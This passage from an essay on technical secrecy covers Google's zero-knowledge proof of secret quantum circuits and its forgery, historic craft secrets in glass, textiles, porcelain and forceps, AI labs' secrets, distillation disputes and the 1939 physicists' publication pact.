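Google chose a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a thing with stated properties and is designed to reveal nothing else about it. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random additions, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. Software then produced a short proof that the program had run on a circuit that passed within the stated limits. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. The program generates the test additions from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick easy ones.

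Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the circuit is always right, but Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. A circuit that got one addition in a thousand wrong would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing on a single attempt.

Google also published a hash of each circuit. Under Aaronson's post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, one reader objected that a hash of something nobody has seen adds nothing to anyone's knowledge. Craig Gidney, who had designed the circuits, replied that the proof shows that the hash belongs to a circuit that passed the tests. Other readers brought up Hooke's and Galileo's anagrams. Galileo's anagram about Saturn came with no proof of its subject, which made it much harder for Kepler to decipher.

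### A forgery and a match

About two weeks later, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is absurd, but Google's software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Ryan had found mistakes in the program that tested the circuits. The program failed to reject invalid instructions, some of which carried out a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. It also allowed a circuit to erase a qubit in a way that no quantum computer can.

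The cryptography behind the proof correctly showed that a program had run and produced a certain result, but the program had bugs. Google fixed them, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Ryan concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in the people who wrote the software instead of the scientists. He could find the bugs only because Google had published the testing program and clear instructions for using it.

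The circuits stayed secret until about 1 June, when a French researcher published his own. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher released the design and the code so that others could reproduce the result in full.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
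|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged proof | 1,164 | 0 claimed, about 6 million in fact |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

### Why the secret could not last

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and admitted that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. He explains why in his post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026).

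Google's earlier papers had already revealed the main idea. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and a few months before the announcement the team had published a more efficient way to multiply, for an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them, as Schrottenloher did. Gidney thinks this problem is general, because researchers build different circuits from the same parts, so keeping one secret requires keeping others.

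The announcement also attracted attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought that a famous unsolved puzzle could easily multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. One public contest was already starting as a direct result of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest of this kind, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to improve a point-addition circuit. A program checked every entry, and each improvement became public for others to build on. By 26 July, a version suited to the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million Toffoli gates, fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. It makes an error about once in 500 additions, more often than Google's circuits do, and the organisers caution that differences in method rule out a strict comparison.

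Gidney's next reason was that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. He recalled George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Google had told its rivals that a better circuit existed and exactly how good it was.

Finally, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. Gidney thought that in a world with working quantum computers, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. He concluded that the benefits of Google's approach were negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly".

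The dates fit his argument. For some ten months after Gidney found the improvement, nobody outside knew it existed, and Schrottenloher matched it about two months after it was announced. The paper on multiplication had been public for several months before the announcement. But this is a single case in a busy field, and Chinese researchers posted a related design within days of Google's paper, so somebody might have found the circuits soon anyway.

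Openness is also easy to defend in this case, because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the circuits. Google's secrecy therefore prevented no attacks, and losing the secret caused no theft. Gidney puts the chance that a capable machine could exist within years at between 10% and 50%. If one did exist, his point about threats would be a reason not to announce a secret, but not a reason to publish the circuits.

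### Publishing everything or nothing

Around the end of 2025, Aaronson had warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (Aaronson), he compared these researchers to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists working in Britain. In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result only through military channels. A year earlier, Frisch and Lise Meitner had published an explanation of nuclear fission.

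Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he heard of Google's plan, but the security experts he most respected disagreed with him. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish, even if it scared people who were still using vulnerable cryptography, because perhaps those people needed to be scared.

An important difference between the two cases is that a bank can start replacing its cryptography after reading Google's figure, whereas a city could not have protected itself by reading Frisch and Peierls's. A reader of Aaronson's blog raised another doubt, asking how an organisation able to build such a quantum computer could be unable to work out how to run Shor's algorithm on it.

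Marin Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, agrees with Gidney that open publication is better for defenders. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), he counted 63 days from Google's announcement to the end of the secret. But he expects lawyers and security officials to see those 63 days as a reason to publish nothing. He argues in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026) that people could work out Google's secret because they had the company's claim that the circuits existed, exact figures, a trail of earlier papers and the names of the team. A laboratory that publishes nothing gives them none of these clues. Ivezic therefore thinks that only full openness and full silence are stable, and that nearly every pressure on institutions favours silence.

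Nobody would announce such a change. Papers would become rarer, and outsiders couldn't tell a laboratory that had found nothing from one that wasn't allowed to publish. Ivezic has heard rumours that this has already begun, though he stresses that he can't verify them. His business helps organisations prepare for quantum attacks, so he stands to gain from fear of hidden progress, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the rumours.

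Total silence is hard to keep when many people need to know. Rumours about Anthropic's November paper spread before the company announced anything, and Hoskinson's hash came from someone who wanted to show that he was in the know. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses but gave no figures for a rival to aim at, which was neither of Ivezic's stable options. They left fewer clues than Google did, but it is now public knowledge that the weaknesses can be found and which companies have found them.

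Ivezic worries that silence will also help frauds. When researchers normally publish, the lack of a paper counts against anyone who claims to have broken a famous code. If the best results are secret, a fraud can say that the government won't let him show his. Ivezic would therefore demand a demonstration. Someone who can break a code can factor a number from a public challenge, or forge a signature for a key he was never given, without explaining how. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians did much the same when they competed to solve equations by secret methods, a precedent Aaronson mentioned for Google's proof. Checking such an answer takes only simple, well-tested software, which avoids the kind of bug that Ryan exploited. Google could not have given such a demonstration, because its circuits were for a machine that nobody had built.

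## Craft secrets: guarding workers, tools and methods

Craftsmen showed that they had a secret method by selling what they made with it. Anyone who bought a Venetian goblet could see that the glassmakers knew how to make clear glass, so the glassmakers didn't need an anagram or a zero-knowledge proof to show it. Keeping the method secret while selling the product was harder, because a whole workforce had to know at least part of the method. Some governments therefore forbade the workers to leave.

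### Murano

In 1291 the government of Venice ordered all glass furnaces to move to Murano, an island about 1.5 km north of the city. The historian Francesca Trivellato writes in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008) that the government wanted to avoid fires in the city, though popular histories often say the move was meant to isolate the glassmakers and their secrets. Venice did treat glassmaking methods as an affair of state, and it severely punished people who took skills or raw materials abroad. Trivellato adds that people frequently broke these rules.

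A spy would have learned little from the guild's statutes. The first set, from 1271, had only three technical rules, one of which limited each furnace to three openings. Masters kept their recipes in private books, which were so valuable that families included them in dowries and rivals sometimes stole them. But all the furnaces stood along one street, and news of an improvement travelled fast. In the first half of the fifteenth century, Murano glassmakers developed a crystal glass more transparent than any before it, and within a few decades most producers on the island could make it.

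The method took about a century longer to spread abroad. From the second half of the sixteenth century, glassmakers escaped from Murano and set up workshops all over Europe, where they made luxury glass in the Venetian style. According to the conference proceedings *Actes du deuxième colloque international de l'association Verre et Histoire*, chemical analysis cannot distinguish this glass from Venetian glass. In 1612 a Florentine priest, Antonio Neri, published some of the techniques in the first printed book on glass technology.

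The punishments may have helped the craft spread. The Courtauld's *From Venice to London* notes that many emigrants settled abroad because they were afraid to go home, and that they trained local people in the craft. A glassmaker who could have returned safely after a year or two would have had less time to teach.

France did the most damage. In June 1665 three Murano glassmakers and some fellow townsmen beat up a priest. While they worried about arrest, an agent named Marco Bormioli was on the island hiring technicians for Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV who wanted France to make its own mirrors. The three glassmakers accepted his offer. According to Zecchin's *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia*, about ten Muranese spent almost three years teaching the French. They were reluctant, but they gave away their secrets when drunk.

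Venice persuaded them to return. One of the emigrants had died, which frightened the others, and Venice promised them a pardon, their travel expenses and a workshop paid for by the mirror-makers' guild. It did not provide the workshop. The three men started a business anyway, but it failed, and in 1670 they tried to return to France. Colbert no longer wanted them, presumably because his own workers had learned what they needed.

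Venice lost its lead in large mirrors to a process that the emigrants had not brought with them. Venetians made a mirror by blowing a cylinder of glass and stretching it flat by hand. In 1688 a French patent covered a different method, in which workers poured molten glass onto a large surface and then polished it. This produced much bigger plates in half the time, and unskilled workers could do most of the work. Inventors in England and Bohemia had also found ways, in 1676, to make fine crystal from cheaper ingredients. By the early eighteenth century the Venetians were copying the Bohemians.

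Murano's glassmakers did not adopt the French casting process. Trivellato explains that it needed far more capital than Venetian mirror-making, and that adopting it would have meant competing with the French on world markets. Murano turned to small mirrors and glass beads. European traders exchanged many of the beads in West Africa for gold, ivory and enslaved people. Venice lost its secret and its lead in luxury glass, but in the second half of the eighteenth century Murano made about twice as much glass as it had two hundred years earlier.

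### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

Britain tried the same policy on a much larger scale. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. They covered textiles, metals, clocks, glass, pottery and several other trades, and from 1749 it was a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. An official notice in The Gazette shows that for cotton, steel and iron, the export ban also covered machine parts, models and plans. Anyone who sued an offender could keep half of what the offender forfeited.

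French manufacturers went on recruiting British workers regardless. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that the manufacturers or their agents crossed to England, visited factories, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered the workers high wages. Once a worker was in France, his new employer kept him there with contracts, debts and a passport system that the police helped run. Some employers trusted their recruits enough to send them back to England for the latest machines and more workers.

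The best-known emigrant, Samuel Slater, had learned how the machines worked in a water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire. He decided to leave for the United States after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to a man named John Hague and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. According to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, he sailed in 1789, aged 21, disguised as a farmer. The merchant Moses Brown had repeatedly failed to start a mill in Rhode Island. A year after Slater arrived, the country's first working water-powered textile mill was running there.

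Slater took nothing in writing except his indenture papers, which proved that he had served an apprenticeship. According to American Heritage, customs officers searched passengers thoroughly, and British agents and the navy intercepted nearly all the machines that Americans tried to smuggle out, some in boxes labelled "glassware". One spinning mule did reach Philadelphia in 1783, but the man who tried to assemble it failed, although he had built a simpler spinning machine there some years before. The ban on machines worked fairly well in the 1780s, and a machine was of little use without an expert anyway. The ban on skilled workers leaving mattered more, but customs officers had no way to find what a worker had memorized.

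Slater's mill opened about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, the kind of spinning machine on which such mills depended. The bans explain at most part of that delay, because the United States also fought a war for independence in those years and had few mechanics who could build complicated machinery. Jeremy concludes that market forces and technical constraints shaped the timing along with the efforts of governments.

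According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the laws, and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined one by any law, old or new. The committee also found that many British artisans abroad wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished for returning. Like the rules of Venice, the British laws had kept some of the emigrants in foreign workshops. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration that year.

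The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, with a licensing system that made less and less sense. British firms could export steam engines freely. With a licence, they could export the machines that prepare cotton for spinning, but not the machines that spin it. Customs officers told Parliament they found it very hard to tell prohibited machines from permitted ones, as Hansard recorded in 1825.

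In February 1841 Mark Philips, a member of Parliament for Manchester, presented the machine-makers' complaints to the House of Commons. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records that smugglers charged 40 to 50% of a bulky machine's value to get it out of the country, 10 to 25% for a small one, and an average of 25% for all the machinery in a cotton mill. One exporter boasted of having shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. When the Board of Trade refused another man a licence, he told the official that the machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

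Because smuggling was so reliable, the ban worked much like a tax on foreign buyers. This encouraged them to build their own machines, and the machine-makers said that continental firms could by then make some machines for less than the price of smuggled English ones. British law helped them by allowing the export of most machine tools, the equipment for making other machines. In some years Britain exported enough tools to equip eight or ten of its largest machine works. An English inventor with a foreign patent on a prohibited machine might have to give his drawings to a foreign builder, since he could not legally supply the machine himself.

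The machine-makers wanted the law repealed so that they could sell more, and they may have exaggerated how easy smuggling was. But legal machinery exports also grew, from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840, so foreigners were certainly getting a great deal of British equipment. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) draws on the Board of Trade's records and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the officials showed great ingenuity, but that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

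British experts disagreed about how much was left to protect. In the 1820s London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias to copy the new textile machines. Manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow replied that a copyist needed a full-sized machine, and that even a model was not enough. Jeremy suspects that both sides were generalising from their own workshops. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal and forgot that foreigners did not have them yet.

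The argument continued in 1841, when The Spectator reported the evidence of Ashton, a cotton manufacturer. He said he feared nothing from foreigners so long as Britain kept its artisans at home. By then British artisans had been free to leave for seventeen years, and Britain was still the world's leading industrial power.

### Porcelain

Chinese potters were making porcelain more than a thousand years ago, but Europeans did not learn how until the eighteenth century. Portuguese and then Dutch merchants shipped it to Europe in enormous quantities, so Europeans had plenty of samples to study. But firing transforms the materials, so they could learn little from a finished plate about how potters had made it. Some European writers thought porcelain was made from ground eggshells or seashells that had been buried for a century.

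Distance probably protected the secret more than any law did. The method reached China's neighbours much earlier, since Korea was making fine porcelain by the fifteenth century. Japan began in the early seventeenth, after its armies had invaded Korea and brought potters home.

The European breakthrough came in Saxony, whose ruler, Augustus the Strong, had locked up a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, who claimed that he could make gold. Böttger failed at that, but in 1708 he produced a true porcelain with the scholar Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had spent years studying how minerals behave at very high temperatures. Augustus opened a factory in the castle at Meissen in 1710. Böttger and Tschirnhaus did not have a Chinese recipe. A French Jesuit, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home a detailed account of the Chinese method, but he wrote his first letter about it in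 1712. The two men rediscovered porcelain independently, though they had the finished product in front of them and knew that it could be made.

Augustus guarded the method more closely than Venice had guarded glass. The castle was easy to watch, the staff swore to keep silent, and the few men trusted with the recipe knew only parts of it. In Vienna, Claudius du Paquier set out to hire them. His first recruit from Meissen, Christoph Conrad Hunger, was a decorator who knew less than he claimed, and the early attempts to make porcelain failed. Du Paquier then hired Samuel Stölzel, who understood the clay and the kilns. Stölzel arrived in 1719, and the Vienna factory was soon making real porcelain.

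Because Meissen had divided up the method, du Paquier needed some time to find the right man. Meissen still kept its monopoly for only about a decade, while China had kept Europe ignorant for most of a millennium. Vienna was a few hundred kilometres from Meissen and its workers spoke the same language, so a discontented Meissen worker could leave for Vienna, while a Jingdezhen potter had no easy way to offer his services to a German prince.

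Du Paquier had trouble paying Stölzel, who went back to Meissen in 1720, reportedly after spoiling some of the materials in Vienna. He brought with him a gifted young painter, Johann Gregorius Höroldt, whose designs made Meissen far more successful. Meissen took Stölzel back, but the Vienna factory still had the method, and workers who learned it there later took it to other German factories. Hunger, meanwhile, had gone on to help found a porcelain factory in Venice.

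### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens were a French Protestant family who came to England in 1569 and became famous for delivering babies in difficult labours. Their secret was the obstetric forceps, two curved blades that go in one at a time, lock together around the baby's head and let the practitioner pull. One of two brothers, both called Peter, probably invented the forceps around 1600, and the family kept them secret for four generations.

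The usual account of how the Chamberlens hid their forceps may be embellished. In that account, two men carried the instrument into the house in a large gilded box, and the Chamberlens then sent everybody else out of the room, blindfolded the mother, and covered the clink of metal with other noises. The forceps were well suited to concealment because one person could use them behind a closed door and had to tell only his relatives, whereas a glassworks needs a staff.

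Without forceps, a surgeon facing an obstructed birth could often only kill the baby with hooks and remove it, hoping to save the mother. A caesarean nearly always killed her. The Chamberlens' forceps offered a way to save both, but the family was fashionable and expensive, with queens among its patients. They could attend only a small share of the births in London, which numbered more than ten thousand a year by the late seventeenth century.

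In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris and tried to sell the secret. François Mauriceau, the leading French authority on childbirth, asked him to prove it on a woman whose pelvis was so deformed that Mauriceau had been unable to deliver her. Chamberlen worked for about three hours and failed, and she died soon afterwards. The test was a poor one, since forceps could hardly have helped in so extreme a case, but Chamberlen lost the sale because of it.

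He then translated Mauriceau's textbook into English. In the preface he announced that his family could deliver such babies without hooks, and he apologised for not saying how. He explained that his father and brothers made their living by the method, so it was not his to give away. He did not claim that the instrument would be dangerous in other hands. Although the announcement was public, like Google's later one about its quantum circuits, other practitioners took some sixty years to catch up. They did not know whether to look for an instrument, a drug or a way of moving the hands.

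Chamberlen eventually sold something to practitioners in Amsterdam, who kept it secret and charged others to learn it. Two doctors bought the Dutch secret and published it in 1753, revealing a single lever. Historians disagree about whether Chamberlen cheated his customers by selling them half of the instrument or the method changed as it passed from person to person.

By then the forceps were no longer a secret in England. The last Hugh Chamberlen, who had no sons, may have revealed the design before he died in 1728, and the surgeon Edmund Chapman described forceps in print in 1733. A Flemish surgeon, Jean Palfyn, had shown a pair of unjoined metal "hands" in Paris about a decade earlier. Nobody is sure how much of the design was his own and how much he had heard from London. In 1813 the occupants of the Chamberlens' former house in Essex found several of the original instruments under the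 floor.

Nobody knows how many people died because the forceps were kept secret. Publication would not have saved all of them, because clumsy practitioners injured mothers and babies with the instrument once it was common, and the obstetrician William Hunter thought it did more harm than good. But over more than a century, the secrecy must have led to many deaths. The women affected could not protest because they did not know the instrument existed.

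### AI researchers who change employers

Like craftsmen, AI companies risk losing their secrets when workers leave for a competitor, and the law protects them less than Venice protected its guilds. Many leading American AI companies are in California, which since 1872 has refused to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from several rivals, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. One recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on OpenAI's o1, a model whose training method OpenAI had kept secret.

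A researcher who moves to a new employer can be valuable without taking any documents. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is about ideas that did not work, and someone who remembers which ones failed can save the new employer months of expensive experiments. Trade-secret law can apply to what an employee has memorised, but it is much easier to prove that he copied a file.

The lawsuits therefore tend to be about files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential material before he was due to start at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI too, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it described misconduct by xAI's former employees but none by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to file an amended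 complaint.

Prosecutors had a stronger case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. He had copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case proves a leak, but not whether any Chinese company built something with what he took. Slater's mill, where the machines ran, is better evidence of a successful transfer.

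### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Most earlier language models began their answer at once, whereas o1 first wrote a long chain of reasoning in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. It also published graphs showing that results improved with more of this training and more time spent reasoning. It withheld the details of the training and showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

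DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of a similar model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the training. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a model with comparable results.

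DeepSeek's core method was simple. The company took a model it had already trained on ordinary text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. In one experiment, DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning, yet its score on the competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned by itself to write longer chains of reasoning and to reconsider its mistakes.

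That experiment is good evidence of reinvention. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, publicly wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and he had little reason to flatter a competitor. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both can be true, because a company may work out a training method for itself and still save effort by training on another company's outputs. There is no public evidence that anyone leaked the method from OpenAI.

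The secret lasted longer than the four months between o1 and R1. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI was working on a project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had the essential idea at least fourteen months before R1 came out. Google's circuits had also stayed secret for much longer before the announcement than after it.

### Distillation

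European potters could learn very little about making porcelain from a finished plate, but a model can learn a great deal from another model's answers. DeepSeek used R1 to help generate about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models on them. A medium-sized one solved 72.6% of the competition problems. When DeepSeek trained a model of the same size directly by reinforcement learning, it solved only 47.0%. The model trained on R1's examples was better and much cheaper to make, which helps explain why OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning.

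In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was disguising where its requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

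The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had already answered the earlier charge about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper. It said it had not deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data contained some text written by those models, as almost all web training data did by then.

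Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own logs. Both companies also gain if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. Still, the figures are specific, and a company that was behind would clearly be tempted to distill on this scale. The figures also suggest that copying explains more in some cases than in others. DeepSeek used more than five times as many examples to train its own small models as the 150,000 exchanges attributed to it here, so those exchanges could hardly account for everything it can do, though well-chosen questions might have filled particular gaps.

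Unlike a leak, distillation gives the copyist neither the weights nor the training method, only the abilities that show up in the answers he collects. A company can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. It can prevent distillation completely by not releasing the model, but then it can't sell access to the model.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

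The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough upper limit on how long an ordinary ability stays exclusive after a company releases it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about a year. In October 2025 it used an index that combines many tests and found that open-weight models had taken about three months on average to catch up. The two methods differ, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between these estimates, and both predate the models of 2026.

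Readers can't tell from the lag how the open-weight developers caught up. Hired staff, distillation, published research and their own inventions all shorten it, and a developer may use several of these at once. The lag also starts on the day a closed model is released, so it leaves out any earlier internal use. A company that uses a model internally for six months before selling it has the ability to itself for those months, when nobody outside can distil the model.

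The averages also leave out unusual skills, because tests mostly measure skills that many developers are trying to improve. These include mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and the method behind R1 works well.

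## Scientists who agreed not to publish

The craftsmen and companies in the last section owned the methods they hid and could punish a worker who revealed one. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a secret that nobody owned. They worked for rival laboratories in several countries, and any one of those laboratories could end the secrecy by publishing.

### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933. He imagined a chain reaction in which a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, would make a nucleus release two more neutrons, which would do the same to two more nuclei, and so on until the material gave off an enormous amount of energy. Nobody knew of a nucleus that behaved this way, and the historian Alex Wellerstein considers Szilard half crank and half visionary. Szilard patented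 the idea in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard did not expect a patent to stop the Germans. He hoped British officials would take an interest and fund research, but they didn't.

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent.

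At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. This process, nuclear fission, made Szilard's idea plausible. The important question now was whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons of its own, and how many. Szilard had moved to New York, where he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

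On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. He explained the danger and said he might send a cable if his colleagues agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. The French therefore learned that they had a formidable competitor and had no reason to think he supported Szilard. No cable came for weeks. In March, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

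### Joliot refuses

The physicists at Columbia had just found the same thing. They finished writing it up on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority.

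When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Joliot would have to join in eventually, because the Columbia group could read the French results but the French could not read Columbia's. Szilard was assuming that Joliot cared more about reading other people's results than about getting credit for his own.

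On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, sent Paris a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. Under their plan, laboratories would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could make a bomb or that the secret would keep, but agreed to go along. A group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* joined too.

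Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They found it hard to believe that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact, especially since they had heard of it only from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. And copies of the withheld papers, passed around four countries, would probably reach Germany anyway.

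They also thought the Americans had already broken the silence, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group announced the French discovery in February. That group had seen only a few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard pointed this out, but Joliot cabled back: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." The American government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, blames a different publication, a *Physical Review* letter submitted before all the Americans had joined.

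The group's second paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It reported between three and four neutrons per fission. The true average is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart credits the paper with starting official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. George Pegram, the senior physicist Fermi and Szilard had asked to settle their argument, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

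A successful pact would probably have gained only months, because Germans had discovered fission and newspapers were already writing about uranium explosives. But the experiment took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Joliot and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do it, when only theirs were. Each would have had less reason to hurry if he had known that.

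### Silence a year later

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing anything of military interest, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, carried on. In February 1940 Szilard sent *Physical Review* detailed calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor could work, and asked the editor not to print them. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withdraw a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a sacrifice for someone who had yet to make a name, and suggested a fund to top up the salaries of young physicists who held back their work.

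The government was little help. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein had led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but it rarely met. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard told Turner that Szilard's own paper was secret, implying that there was an official programme for withholding papers. No such programme existed, but Turner asked the journal to delay his paper.

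On 15 June *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting the discovery of neptunium, whose formation was the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. They had not connected their discovery with fission. Szilard could persuade only people who came to him with a worrying result, so he could not stop a paper that McMillan and Abelson thought harmless.

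Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already setting up a review system. Breit chaired a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. (Weart dates Breit's first move to around the start of June, while the Smyth Report dates it to a meeting in April.) His committee circulated the papers by post, let the harmless ones through and held the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit.

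The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier, but France was now collapsing. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, although no law required anyone to obey it.

The committee's best-known secret was plutonium. A team at Berkeley submitted its papers on the new element in early 1941, and *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946, eight months after a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki, with a footnote explaining the delay. Ball (2004) points out in *Out in the open* that plutonium was an obvious next step once neptunium was in print. As with Google's quantum circuits, a published result gave outsiders much of what they needed to find the withheld one.

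### Graphite and the German reactor

The strongest claim for the physicists' silence is that it misled Germany about graphite. The kind of reactor both sides wanted needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon that industry made in bulk, and heavy water, which was very scarce.

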